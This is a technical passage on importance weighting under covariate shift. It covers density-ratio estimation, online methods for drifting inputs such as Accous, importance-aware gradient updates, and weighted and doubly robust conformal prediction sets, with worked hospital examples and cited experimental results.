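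**A source-versus-target classifier.** The analyst pools n_s source inputs and n_t target inputs, labels each by its origin, and trains a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that input x came from the target sample. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it did are n_t t(x) to n_s s(x), so

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

Suppose there are 1,000 source patients, 200 of them older, and 100 target patients, 50 of them older. The probability that an older patient in the pool comes from the target is 50/250 = 0.2, so the odds are 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 1,000/100 gives a weight of 2.5. For a younger patient, the odds are 50/800 = 0.0625 and the weight is 0.625.

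Without the factor n_s/n_t, every weight here would be ten times too small. If the training loss has no penalty term, this does not change which model fits best, because all the weights are scaled equally. But it would turn an error estimate of 12.5% into one of 1.25%. Some software balances the two classes automatically during training, in which case c(x) already reflects equal sample sizes and the analyst should leave the factor out.

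The classifier must give accurate probabilities, a stricter requirement than separating the two samples well. But it can learn its own features. KLIEP and uLSIF, by contrast, typically use kernel functions that the analyst picks in advance, as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori show that all four methods are special cases of a framework based on Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Each convex function gives a different estimator, with a loss that combines an average over source inputs with an average over target inputs. A candidate ratio's error is the amount by which its loss exceeds the true ratio's loss. Because target inputs affect the loss only through an average, each new one can update the loss as soon as it arrives.

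None of these methods works well when the two distributions are far apart, because samples from one carry little information about the other. Even when the distributions overlap well, the methods need many target inputs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) removes the usual assumption that the ratio has an upper limit. Its method first estimates a relative ratio, the target density divided by a mixture of the two densities, which cannot exceed 10 if the mixture is 10% target. The method then truncates this estimate and converts it back into an ordinary ratio. Its guarantee requires the number of unlabelled inputs to grow as a power of the number of labelled ones, but a drifting stream may supply only a few inputs before the distribution changes again.

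### Short windows and long windows

Estimating the weights online requires choosing how long a window of past inputs to use. A short window contains few inputs, so the weights are noisy, but lengthening it adds inputs from a distribution that no longer applies, which makes the weights stale.

Suppose the share of older patients rises steadily from 20% to 50% over 1,000 new patients. At the end, the correct weight for an older source patient is 2.5. The hospital estimates the current share from its last k patients and divides by 20%. The typical errors in the weight are:

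| Window (patients) | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 180 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best window here is about 180 patients. In general, for a window of length k, the noise shrinks as 1/√k and the staleness grows as kΔ, where Δ is the drift per step. Balancing the two gives a window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3), a rate that *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) cites as optimal. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error halves.

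The hospital does not know Δ, and Δ may vary. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) gives a rule for choosing the window from the data. For each candidate window, the rule fits a model and compares it with the models fitted on every shorter window. The candidate fails if its model does worse than any of them on the more recent data by more than a threshold that allows for noise. The rule then picks the longest window that passes. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies the same principle to forecasts of financial risk. The alternative is to run several windows at once and learn which to trust.

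### From weight errors to dynamic regret

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who averaged over exponents, take this second route in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*. Their method, Accous, starts with N₀ labelled source examples. In each of T rounds it receives as little as one unlabelled input from the current target, re-estimates the density ratio, and refits the predictor on the reweighted source data. It is designed to keep the excess risk low on average over the T rounds. The excess risk in a round is the predictor's expected loss minus that of the best model in its class for that round. The analysis allows the predictor to be misspecified, the setting in which the case for weighting is strongest.

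The argument turns the search for a good predictor into a standard problem in online learning:

1. *Excess risk depends on errors in the weights.* If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are off by ε on average, the weighted loss of any model is off by at most ε. Choosing between two models can then cost at most 2ε. The average excess risk is therefore at most twice the average weight error, plus a term of the order of 1/√N₀, up to logarithmic factors, for having a finite source sample.
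2. *Errors in the weights depend on a loss that needs no labels.* In the Bregman framework, the loss of an estimated ratio exceeds that of the true ratio by at least a constant times the squared error. The average weight error is therefore at most a constant times the square root of the average excess loss.
3. *The total excess loss is a dynamic regret.* Ordinary regret compares an online learner's total loss with that of the best single choice in hindsight. Dynamic regret compares it with a choice that may change every round, here the true ratio for each round. A learner with low dynamic regret keeps up with the drift.

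Accous receives only one or a few inputs per round, and the true ratio does not minimise the loss on them. Following each round's observed loss as closely as possible would therefore fit the noise in a handful of patients.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights and train the predictor separately for a similar reason. An earlier online method for label shift trained the predictor directly, but it relied on unbiased weights, and estimates of a density ratio over inputs are generally biased.

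### An ensemble that looks back over different periods

Accous uses the classifier method with logistic regression. The model of the ratio is exp(−θ·φ(x)), where φ(x) is a set of features, possibly from a neural network, and θ is a vector of parameters to learn. The estimation has three parts:

1. *A schedule of intervals.* Accous divides the timeline into intervals of length 1, then again into intervals of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each interval gets its own base learner, which starts afresh and uses only the data in that interval. In round 1,000, ten base learners are active. The longest-running began in round 512 and others in rounds 768, 896, 960 and 992, while several have only just begun. The number of active learners grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.
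2. *An update for each base learner.* Each one takes an online Newton step, a gradient step rescaled by the gradients accumulated so far, so that it moves less in directions where they have been large.
3. *A meta-learner.* This gives each active base learner a share that depends on its performance so far, and averages their parameters. In stable periods, the long-running learners earn large shares. After a sudden change, the recently started ones overtake them.

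The meta-learner follows a rule called Adapt-ML-Prod. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability for the single data stream that a hospital has, whereas the rule in an earlier design would give a guarantee that holds only on average over the randomness of the data.

### The excess-risk bound

The bound depends on V_T, the total variation of the input distribution over the stream. V_T is the absolute difference between the input densities in consecutive rounds, summed over all inputs and all rounds. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the older group gains 0.3 and the younger group loses 0.3, so V_T is 0.6, whether the change happens gradually or overnight. Changes that later reverse still add to V_T, so if the share swings between the two values ten times, V_T is 6.

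Up to logarithmic factors, the dynamic regret of Accous is at most of the order of T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3) + T/N₀. Dividing by T gives the average per round, and taking the square root, as step 2 of the argument requires, turns it into a bound on the weight error. The result is

average excess risk ≲ N₀^(−1/2) + T^(−1/3) V_T^(1/3),

with a floor of T^(−1/2) on the second term when there is almost no drift. That term equals (V_T / T)^(1/3), and V_T / T is the average drift per round. It is therefore the same Δ^(1/3) that a hospital could achieve with the best fixed window if it knew the speed of the drift in advance. For a fixed V_T, eight times as many rounds halve the term. If V_T grows in proportion to T, the term does not shrink at all. The N₀ term does not shrink with a longer stream either, since new unlabelled inputs cannot make up for a small labelled sample.

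Zhang and colleagues argue that the online rate can hardly be improved even if the true labels arrive after each prediction. But the bound relies on strong assumptions: covariate shift holds in every round, the density ratio stays below a fixed limit, and the true ratio always has the form exp(−θ·φ(x)). The theory can therefore hold when the label model is wrong, as long as the weight model is correct. They suggest relaxing the assumption about the ratio's form by using a richer class of functions, such as neural networks, but leave this to future work.

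### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues mixed two populations in proportions that changed over 10,000 rounds, in four patterns: a steady linear change, a square wave, a sine wave, and random flips between the two populations. They compared Accous with a fixed model, with methods that use only the current round's inputs, and with an otherwise similar estimator that learns from the entire history without restarting. The one-round methods include kernel mean matching, KLIEP, uLSIF and logistic regression, as well as DANN, a neural network that learns features common to source and target. On synthetic data with one new input per round, the average classification errors over five runs were:

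| Pattern of drift | Fixed model | Best one-round method | Entire history | Accous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 32.9% | 36.3% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| Square wave | 33.2% | 35.1% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Sine wave | 32.8% | 35.8% | 33.2% | 31.1% |
| Random flips | 34.1% | 36.3% | 34.9% | 29.6% |

The table shows both sides of the window dilemma. With one input per round, even the best one-round method did worse than no adaptation in every pattern. Using the entire history did worse than no adaptation whenever the distribution kept reversing. With five inputs per round, the best one-round method did better than no adaptation in three of the four patterns, but Accous had the lowest error in all four. In the square-wave test, the meta-learner gave the largest share to the base learner whose interval matched the time between switches.

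The linear pattern is the closest to the gradual drift of an ageing population, and the ensemble added little there. With one input per round, the entire-history estimator had a slightly lower error than the ensemble, though the gap is within the variation between runs. Its advantage was clearer on a small breast-cancer dataset with linear drift, where its error was 3.6%, against 4.6% for Accous and 10.3% for the fixed model. Stale weights may do little harm while the drift is slow and in one direction, because they still correct in the right direction. The ensemble mainly helps when the drift changes pace or direction. When the inputs were a mixture of MNIST and SVHN digit images whose proportions followed a sine wave, learning from the entire history raised the error from the fixed model's 10.0% to 15.4%, while Accous lowered it to 7.7%.

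The gains on other data were smaller. On CIFAR10-CINIC10, two collections of everyday images, Accous improved on the fixed model by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points. On a diabetes dataset, it had the lowest error in every pattern, but the standard deviation between runs was about 4 to 7 points, more than its lead over the fixed model.

A test with real drift used American high-school yearbook photos, with the student's gender as the label. The source photos dated from before 1945, and the later ones arrived in chronological order, ten per round. Accous had the lowest error, while the entire-history estimator kept up at first but got worse after about 400 rounds. The covariate shift assumption is questionable here, because the relationship between haircuts and gender changes with fashion. The result suggests that reweighting can help even when the assumption holds only approximately.

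The experiments fit the theory only loosely. The ratio between two mixtures levels off where one population dominates, so it does not have the exponential form that the theorem requires. The good results therefore suggest that the method can tolerate some error in the model of the weights. But overlap was generous by design, since the synthetic source contained 10% of one population and 90% of the other, so no true weight could exceed 10. The implementation also caps estimated weights at 100, ignores base learners with intervals of one or two rounds, and, in the image tests, trains only the final layer of each network.

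### Later work on the same problem

Running many learners at once takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Non-stationary Online Learning by Wavelets* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids this. It tracks the stream with wavelets, functions that pick out changes at different time scales, and restarts the learner when it detects a large enough change. Qian and colleagues prove that the method achieves optimal dynamic regret with less computation and storage, but they apply it to label shift, not covariate shift.

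Two papers improve the online learning that underlies such estimators. For curved losses such as the squared and logistic losses, the best earlier bound on dynamic regret contained a factor of d^(10/3), where d is the number of parameters. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) reduces this factor to d without changing how the bound depends on the length of the stream and the amount of change. With ten parameters, the factor falls from about 2,150 to 10. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a wrapper that takes any network and any online learning algorithm and chooses how much history to use. It also needs only a logarithmic number of copies. The wrapper isn't limited to the convex models that the theory of Accous requires, but its tests measured classification accuracy, not the quality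 of density ratios.

Other online estimators have similar names but solve different problems. *Online non-parametric likelihood-ratio estimation by Pearson-divergence functional minimization* (de la Concha, Vayatis and Kalogeratos, 2023) updates a kernel estimate as data arrive from two fixed distributions. *Continual Density Ratio Estimation* deals with streams whose past samples the user cannot keep because of limited space or regulation, which could matter for patient records.

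### Taking a step with a large weight

Accous refits the predictor on all the source data in every round. Updating the existing predictor with one gradient step per weighted example takes less computation, but a large weight can make the predictor worse on the example used for that step.

Consider a linear model with prediction p = θ·x and squared loss ½(p − y)². The residual is p − y. For an example with weight h and a learning rate η, the usual approach multiplies the gradient by the weight:

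θ ← θ − hη(p − y)x.

This multiplies the residual by 1 − a, where a = hη(x·x) is the scaled step. If a = 3, the residual becomes −2 times its original value. The prediction is now on the other side of the label and twice as far from it, and the loss has quadrupled. This happens because the gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current prediction, and the slope changes over a step this long.

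Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, start from the principle that an example with weight h should count as h copies of an ordinary example. Their update follows in three steps:

1. Presenting the example h times in a row multiplies the residual by (1 − ηx·x)^h, because each step uses the residual left by the previous one.
2. Splitting each presentation into n smaller ones, with a learning rate of η/n, gives (1 − ηx·x/n)^(nh).
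3. As n grows, this approaches e^(−a), which also makes sense for weights that are not whole numbers.

Every small step for a linear model moves θ along the same direction x, so a single step can reproduce the total effect:

θ ← θ − [(p − y) / (x·x)] × (1 − e^(−a)) x.

With a = 3, the residual shrinks to e^(−3), or about 5%, of its original size. It never changes sign, however large the weight. Updating once with weight h has exactly the same effect as updating twice with weight h/2.

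An older alternative, the implicit update, chooses the new parameters by minimising the example's weighted loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old ones. For squared loss, it divides the residual by 1 + a. The remaining residual, as a multiple of the original, is:

| Scaled step a | Multiplied gradient | Implicit update | Importance-aware update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
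| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | −9 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

The three methods barely differ for small steps. A lower learning rate would also prevent overshooting, but it would have to be small enough for the largest weight in the stream, and examples with ordinary weights would then hardly change the model. The importance-aware update has a closed form for most common losses, including the logistic loss, and takes about as much computation as a gradient step.

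Karampatziakis and Langford tested the updates on four text-classification datasets using active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which labels to request and gives large weights to examples it was unlikely to choose. When the gradient was multiplied by the weight, active learning needed about twice as many labels as ordinary learning on two of the datasets. With the importance-aware update, it needed fewer labels than ordinary learning on all four, by factors of 1.8 to 7.6.

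The update also helped when every weight was 1. For squared loss, 31% of the learning-rate schedules tested came within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy, compared with 3% for standard gradient descent. But after an exhaustive search for the best schedule, the two methods reached about the same accuracy. The main benefit is that the learning rate needs less tuning, which is valuable in a deployed system whose weights keep changing.

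The original theory showed only that the update was not much worse than gradient descent in some restricted cases. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Chen and Orabona, 2023) proves that the update has a strictly better upper bound on regret than gradient descent, under conditions on the shape of the loss that squared loss satisfies. Chen and Orabona also note that the update is part of the default optimiser in Vowpal Wabbit, a widely used library for large-scale learning.

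The importance-aware update prevents overshooting, but it does not make a heavily weighted example more informative. After a scaled step of 3, the prediction for that input has moved 95% of the way to a single observed label, including any noise in it. If the weight was large only because the estimated density ratio was wrong, a move that large is unjustified.

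## Reweighting prediction sets to keep their coverage

A hospital can also leave its model unchanged and use the weights to correct only the prediction sets. If the weights are exact, weighted conformal prediction sets contain the true label on the target with at least the chosen probability, even with a poor model and a small calibration set. But this probability is an average, and the guarantee weakens when the weights are estimated.

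### From scores to a threshold

Tibshirani and colleagues build the set for a new patient with input x in four steps:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of each of the n calibration patients.
2. Add up the weights of all the calibration patients and the new patient's own weight, w(x). Divide each patient's weight by this total to get that patient's share.
3. Sort the calibration scores and place the new patient's share at infinity, because the new score is unknown and could be larger than all the others.
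4. Add up the shares from the smallest score upwards until they reach the desired coverage. The score at that point is the threshold, and the set contains every label whose score does not exceed it.

With equal weights, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the shares, so an analyst who gets the weights from a source-versus-target classifier can leave out the ratio of sample sizes here.

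Suppose nine calibration patients have scores from 1 to 9. The six lowest scores belong to younger patients, with a weight of 0.625 each, and the three highest to older patients, with a weight of 2.5 each. The new patient is older. The ten weights add up to 13.75, which gives these shares:

| Score | Patient | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Younger | 4.5% each | 27.3% after the sixth |
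| 7 | Older | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| 8 | Older | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| 9 | Older | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| Infinity | New patient | 18.2% | 100% |

Without weights, each share would be 10%, so the threshold would be 8 for 80% coverage and 9 for 90%. With weights, the running total at a score of 8 is only 63.6%, so the threshold for 80% coverage rises to 9. The new patient holds 18% of the weight, which leaves the nine calibration patients with 82%. That is too little for 90% coverage, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label.

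Such a set is useless, but it correctly reflects how little three older patients can tell us about the largest tenth of errors among older patients. A younger patient would have only about 5% of the weight and get a threshold of 9 at 90% coverage. A set at 90% coverage is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least nine times the new patient's weight. Density ratios average 1 over the source, so a finite set for an older patient requires about 23 calibration patients, compared with nine without shift.

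### Why the shares are the right ones

If we saw the complete records of all ten patients, labels included, but didn't know which patient was new, we could calculate the probability that it was patient j. If patient j is new, x_j came from the target and the other nine inputs came from the source. The probability of the records is then t(x_j), times s(x_i) for each of the other patients, times the probability of every label given its input. Under covariate shift, the label probabilities are the same whichever patient is new. So is the product of all ten source frequencies, and dividing by both leaves t(x_j)/s(x_j), or w(x_j). The probability that patient j is new is therefore w(x_j) divided by the sum of the weights, which is patient j's share.

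Given the unordered records, the new patient's score is a random draw from the ten scores with these probabilities. With probability at least 90%, it is no larger than the cut-off, the score at which the shares reach 90%. The hospital cannot compute this cut-off because it depends on the unknown new score, but it can replace that score with infinity without losing coverage. If the new score is above the cut-off, increasing it leaves the cut-off unchanged. If it is at or below the cut-off, increasing it either raises the cut-off or leaves it unchanged. Averaging over all possible sets of records gives the coverage guarantee.

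The same reasoning works for label shift, with ratios of label frequencies as weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits that version to Podkopaev and Ramdas. Both versions need the target distribution to be independent of the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) makes explicit. A hospital would violate this condition if it used the calibration results to decide which patients to admit.

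Weighted prediction sets can have higher coverage than intended. Ordinary conformal prediction exceeds the chosen coverage by at most 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. Tibshirani and colleagues note that no comparable limit holds for arbitrary weights, because a single heavily weighted patient can raise the running total of the weights far above its target.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the aircraft-noise data, where a shift had reduced the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 82.2%. The dataset has 1,503 measurements with five inputs. In each of the 5,000 splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and kept half for testing. They created the shift by resampling test points with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of two inputs, so they knew the true weights.

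Average coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from either a logistic regression or a random forest that separated source from target inputs. Coverage varied more from split to split than for ordinary intervals without a shift. To find out why, the researchers ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with the calibration set cut down to the effective sample size. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

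The weighted intervals were longer than the intervals from these smaller calibration sets, as expected when the regression is still fitted to the source. Random-forest weights occasionally produced much longer intervals than logistic-regression weights. In about 2% of cases, the forest gave an input a probability of exactly 1 of coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Without any shift, logistic-regression weights barely changed coverage or length, and random-forest weights made both slightly more variable.

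The experiment was a favourable test because it had only five inputs and the logarithm of the true density ratio was a linear function of them, which is the form logistic regression assumes.

### What estimated weights cost in coverage

Researchers know the weights exactly in some randomised trials, because they set each patient's chance of treatment. A hospital with drifting inputs has to estimate them. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bound the resulting loss. Let ŵ be weights fitted on data separate from the calibration set and scaled to average 1 over the source, and let 1 − α be the desired coverage. Then

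coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ × (source average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|).

The proof treats the estimated weights as the exact weights for a different target, whose density is ŵ(x)s(x). Weighted conformal prediction covers at least 1 − α of that population. Coverage on the real target differs from coverage on this one by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. That distance equals half the average weight error. If the scores have no ties and some moment of the weights above the first is bounded, Lei and Candès also show that coverage is at most 1 − α plus the same half-error and a term that shrinks as the calibration set grows.

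Suppose half of the target patients are older but the hospital estimates 40%. It then weights younger patients by 0.75 and older ones by 2, instead of 0.625 and 2.5. The average error in the weights is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Coverage falls by at most half of that, so 90% intervals still cover at least 80% of target patients. Coverage would fall that far only if the intervals covered every younger patient and no older one. If coverage at the chosen threshold differs by 25 percentage points between the age groups, as it did for the ordinary intervals in the earlier example, the loss is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points.

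The bound also shows how much coverage a badly chosen window could lose. In the earlier example of a steady rise in older patients, the best window has a typical error of 0.23 in their weight, or 4.6 points in their estimated share. Coverage can fall by at most the same 4.6 points on average. A window of all 1,000 patients has a typical error of 0.75, so coverage could fall by up to 15 points. With the same 25-point difference between age groups, the actual losses would be about 1 point for the best window and 4 points for the window of all patients.

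### Combining the weights with a model of the scores

No method can avoid such approximations entirely. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) studies the case in which neither the shift nor the distribution of labels given inputs is known in advance. It proves that, if the label can be any number, any method that guarantees coverage for every possible distribution with a finite sample must produce sets of infinite expected length. The best realistic aim is therefore coverage that approaches the desired level as the data grow.

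To find the threshold, the hospital needs to know what share of target scores lies below any candidate value r. Yang and colleagues combine two ways of estimating it. One weights the source scores. The other fits a model m(r, x) of the probability that a patient with input x has a score of at most r, then averages this probability over recent target inputs. Their estimate is

target average of m(r, x) + source average of ŵ(x) × [1 if the score is at most r, otherwise 0, minus m(r, x)].

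The second term corrects the model's errors. It averages zero if the model is right, whatever the weights are, and exactly cancels the model's error if the weights are right. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust.

Take again the intervals that cover 95% of younger patients, 70% of older ones and so 82.5% of a target split evenly between them. Suppose the weights imply that 40% are older and the model wrongly predicts 80% coverage for older patients:

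| Method | Estimated coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 85% | 2.5 points |
| Model only | 87.5% | 5 points |
| Both combined | 83.5% | 1 point |

The combined error is the product of the two errors, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss of coverage is at most a multiple of this product, plus a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. An earlier result by Lei and Candès, for scores based on estimated quantiles, has an error on the order of the smaller of the two errors instead of their product.

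This could be especially useful under gradual drift. Covariate shift leaves the distribution of scores given inputs unchanged, so the model m does not go out of date the way the weights do. The estimate still needs enough recent inputs to average over, and both parts of it fail if the covariate shift assumption is wrong.

In simulations with 2,000 patients and a target coverage of 90%, the doubly robust intervals covered 90% of outcomes and were 3.29 units wide on average. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the narrowest possible 90% interval is also 3.29 units wide. Standard weighted conformal prediction covered more than 97% of outcomes, and over half of its intervals were infinite. On the airfoil data, under a different simulated shift from the one in the original experiment, over 90% of its intervals were infinite.

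These results are probably due more to errors in the estimated weights than to the size of the shift. With the true weights and a few hundred calibration patients, fewer than 1% of intervals in the synthetic design would be infinite. The comparison is still relevant because analysts usually have only estimated weights.

### Fixed weights for recent data

An alternative is to give up on density ratios and simply trust recent labelled data more. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, without looking at the data. One option is ρ^k for an example that is k steps old, with ρ slightly below 1. The new patient gets a weight of 1, at infinity as before. If the examples are independent, the loss of coverage is at most

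2 × (sum of each weight times d_i) / (1 + sum of the weights),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new patient. The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps the new patient with example i, which changes the distribution at two places in the sequence.

The distances d_i involve both inputs and labels, so the bound allows for concept shift as well as covariate shift, and it requires no estimate of how the distribution changed. If nothing has changed, the bound on the coverage loss is zero, whereas using estimated density ratios can reduce coverage even then. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that uses the model's errors in place of the full data, so drift in features that the model ignores adds nothing to the bound.

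If the older share rises by 0.03 percentage points with each patient, up to 50%, and a label arrives after every patient, the bound gives:

| Weighting of the last 1,000 patients | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective sample size | New patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 points | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| ρ = 0.99 | 5.9 points | 199 | 1% |
| ρ = 0.97 | 1.9 points | 66 | 3% |
| ρ = 0.90 | 0.5 points | 19 | 10% |

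As with a shorter window, faster forgetting reduces the loss from drift but leaves fewer patients to set the threshold. With ρ below 0.90, every 90% interval would be infinite. The bound also overstates the loss. If coverage differed by 25 points between the age groups, equal weights would lose about 4 points, not the 30 given by the bound, and ρ = 0.99 would lose less than 1.

Barber and colleagues applied the method to records of electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch, coverage fell far below 90% for ordinary conformal intervals but stayed close to 90% for the weighted ones.

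Decaying weights cannot replace density ratios if the labels arrive late. If all the calibration patients date from before the drift, they are about equally out of date, and no choice of ρ will help. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the nominal coverage after each observed hit or miss, also needs a supply of new labels. Density ratios need only recent inputs, but they assume covariate shift.

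### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

The probability in the conformal guarantee is an average over new patients and over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws one set and uses it for many patients. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, distinguish expected coverage, which is averaged over calibration sets, from dataset-conditional coverage, which a particular set provides. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that even without a shift, about half of all large calibration sets give slightly less than the nominal coverage. A hospital that draws one of these sets will under-cover its patients until it recalibrates.

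For ordinary 90% intervals and 1,000 calibration patients, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 0.9 points. Weighting usually increases it, and Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives by how much. With known weights and a large calibration set of m patients, the variance of coverage is approximately

[α² × C + (1 − α)² × M] / m,

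where C is the target average of the weight, counting only patients whose label the interval covers, and M is the same average counting only patients whose label it misses. C and M add up to E[w²], the second moment of the weights over the source. At 90% coverage, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.81, so weight on missed patients matters 81 times as much as weight on covered ones.

The effective sample size depends only on the sum of C and M, not on how the weight divides between them. In the example with half older patients, it is 640 for 1,000 calibration patients. The formula gives these figures for intervals with 90% coverage on the target:

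| Patients whose labels the intervals miss | Standard deviation of coverage | Unweighted calibration set with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| Younger only | 0.8 points | 1,371 |
| Both groups at the same rate | 1.2 points | 640 |
| Older only | 1.5 points | 417 |

Coverage can therefore vary much more under one shift than under another with the same effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues found a close match on the airfoil data, but this does not hold in general. In large samples, the match is exact only if, among target patients, the weight is uncorrelated with whether the interval misses. The bottom row is probably closer to most real cases, since models tend to make their largest errors on inputs that were rare in the source, and these inputs get large weights if they become common.

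Pournaderi also proves that the spread shrinks as 1/√m if and only if the second moment of the weights is finite. The largest possible weight does not affect the limit. It does matter in a finite sample, but less than a bound based on it alone would suggest. For example, if a subgroup with a weight of about 21 makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, such a bound would treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. Pournaderi's finite-sample bound depends mainly on the average of the largest weights in the target, taken over the share of patients that the intervals may miss. For 95% coverage, that is the 5% of target patients with the largest weights, whose average weight is 5.2 in this example.

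In the age example, with known weights and 1,000 calibration patients, this bound guarantees that 90% intervals have a true coverage of at least 85.7% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The large-sample formula gives about 87.6% in the least favourable case, where the intervals miss only older patients. Under the bound, a hospital can be 95% confident that its own calibration set gives at least 90% coverage if it raises the nominal level to about 93.7%, which makes the intervals wider.

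Pournaderi shows that, if the ratio follows a parametric model, coverage can vary less with weights estimated from the calibration patients than with the true weights. Suppose 20% of the source population is older but, by chance, 22% of the calibration patients are. The estimated weights would correct this imbalance, which the true weights would leave in place. An analyst who uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data to measure how much coverage varies, needs to re-estimate the weights in every resample, because keeping them fixed gives the wrong spread.

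Even a small shift can make a particular calibration set unreliable. Wang and Goel construct a target distribution that differs from the source only by extra probability in a tiny region. As the region shrinks, the total variation distance stays small, but the density ratio inside the region grows without limit. The number of calibration examples needed also grows without limit, even with exact weights. To address this, they cap the weights and aim for slightly higher coverage.

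### Coverage within subgroups

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage target while covering 98% of younger patients and 82% of older ones. Weighting corrects the mix of patients in the average but does not correct differences in coverage between groups. The threshold varies between patients only through the new patient's share of the total weight, which is tiny when the calibration set is large. If the score is the absolute error, younger and older patients therefore get intervals of nearly the same width, even if predictions for older patients are much less accurate.

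Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage at every individual input, for all distributions, unless its intervals have infinite expected length. They describe a partial remedy that weights calibration patients by closeness to a chosen input. This guarantees average coverage near that input, but the analyst has to choose the input in advance and recompute every interval to use a different one.

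Better scores can reduce the differences, but without such a guarantee. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) reports simulations of 11 methods in which the spread of the target inputs was 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times that of the source inputs. Five of the methods adapt their intervals to the input, for instance by estimating how large the scores tend to be at each input. Without density ratios, the average coverage of these five methods could be far from the desired level when the spread changed. With density ratios, they reached the desired level, and most also had more even coverage across inputs than standard weighted conformal prediction. A version based on linear quantile regression was less stable when the true relation was not linear.

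If the groups that matter are few and known, the hospital can calibrate a separate threshold for each one. A change in the age mix alone would then not affect coverage in either age group, and the hospital would not need to estimate a density ratio. However, each group needs enough calibration patients of its own, and the method does not protect coverage if the mix of patients also changes within the groups.

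## Limited overlap, extreme weights and high-dimensional inputs

Importance weighting can fail even when the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed. Reweighting cannot supply the missing labels when the training data contain no examples in a region where new inputs fall, and when there are only a few, the result depends on those few examples. Both problems are more common when inputs have many dimensions, which also makes the weights harder to estimate.

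### Where the source has no examples

Suppose 10% of a hospital's new patients are over 85 and the source data contains nobody that old. The model might be right about all of these patients or wrong about all of them, and the source data cannot be used to tell which. If the reweighted error for the other 90% of patients is 12%, the overall error could be from 0.9 × 12% = 10.8% to 10.8% + 10% = 20.8%. For the same reason, a method that guaranteed coverage for the over-85s, however their outcomes are distributed, would have to give them prediction sets too large to be useful.

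Most models still give a prediction for such inputs, but its quality depends on how the model extrapolates. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of building 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets, each with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. Under the soft shift, the new inputs usually leaned towards one end of a variable such as temperature, but the source still covered the whole range. Under the hard shift, the new inputs on five of the datasets lay entirely beyond the source's range, for instance concrete older than 28 days. On the other two, the relation between inputs and labels changed instead.

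Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of points on every dataset. Under the hard shift, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always return a finite interval fell to between 40% and 75%. On the five datasets without overlap, their coverage averaged 46%.

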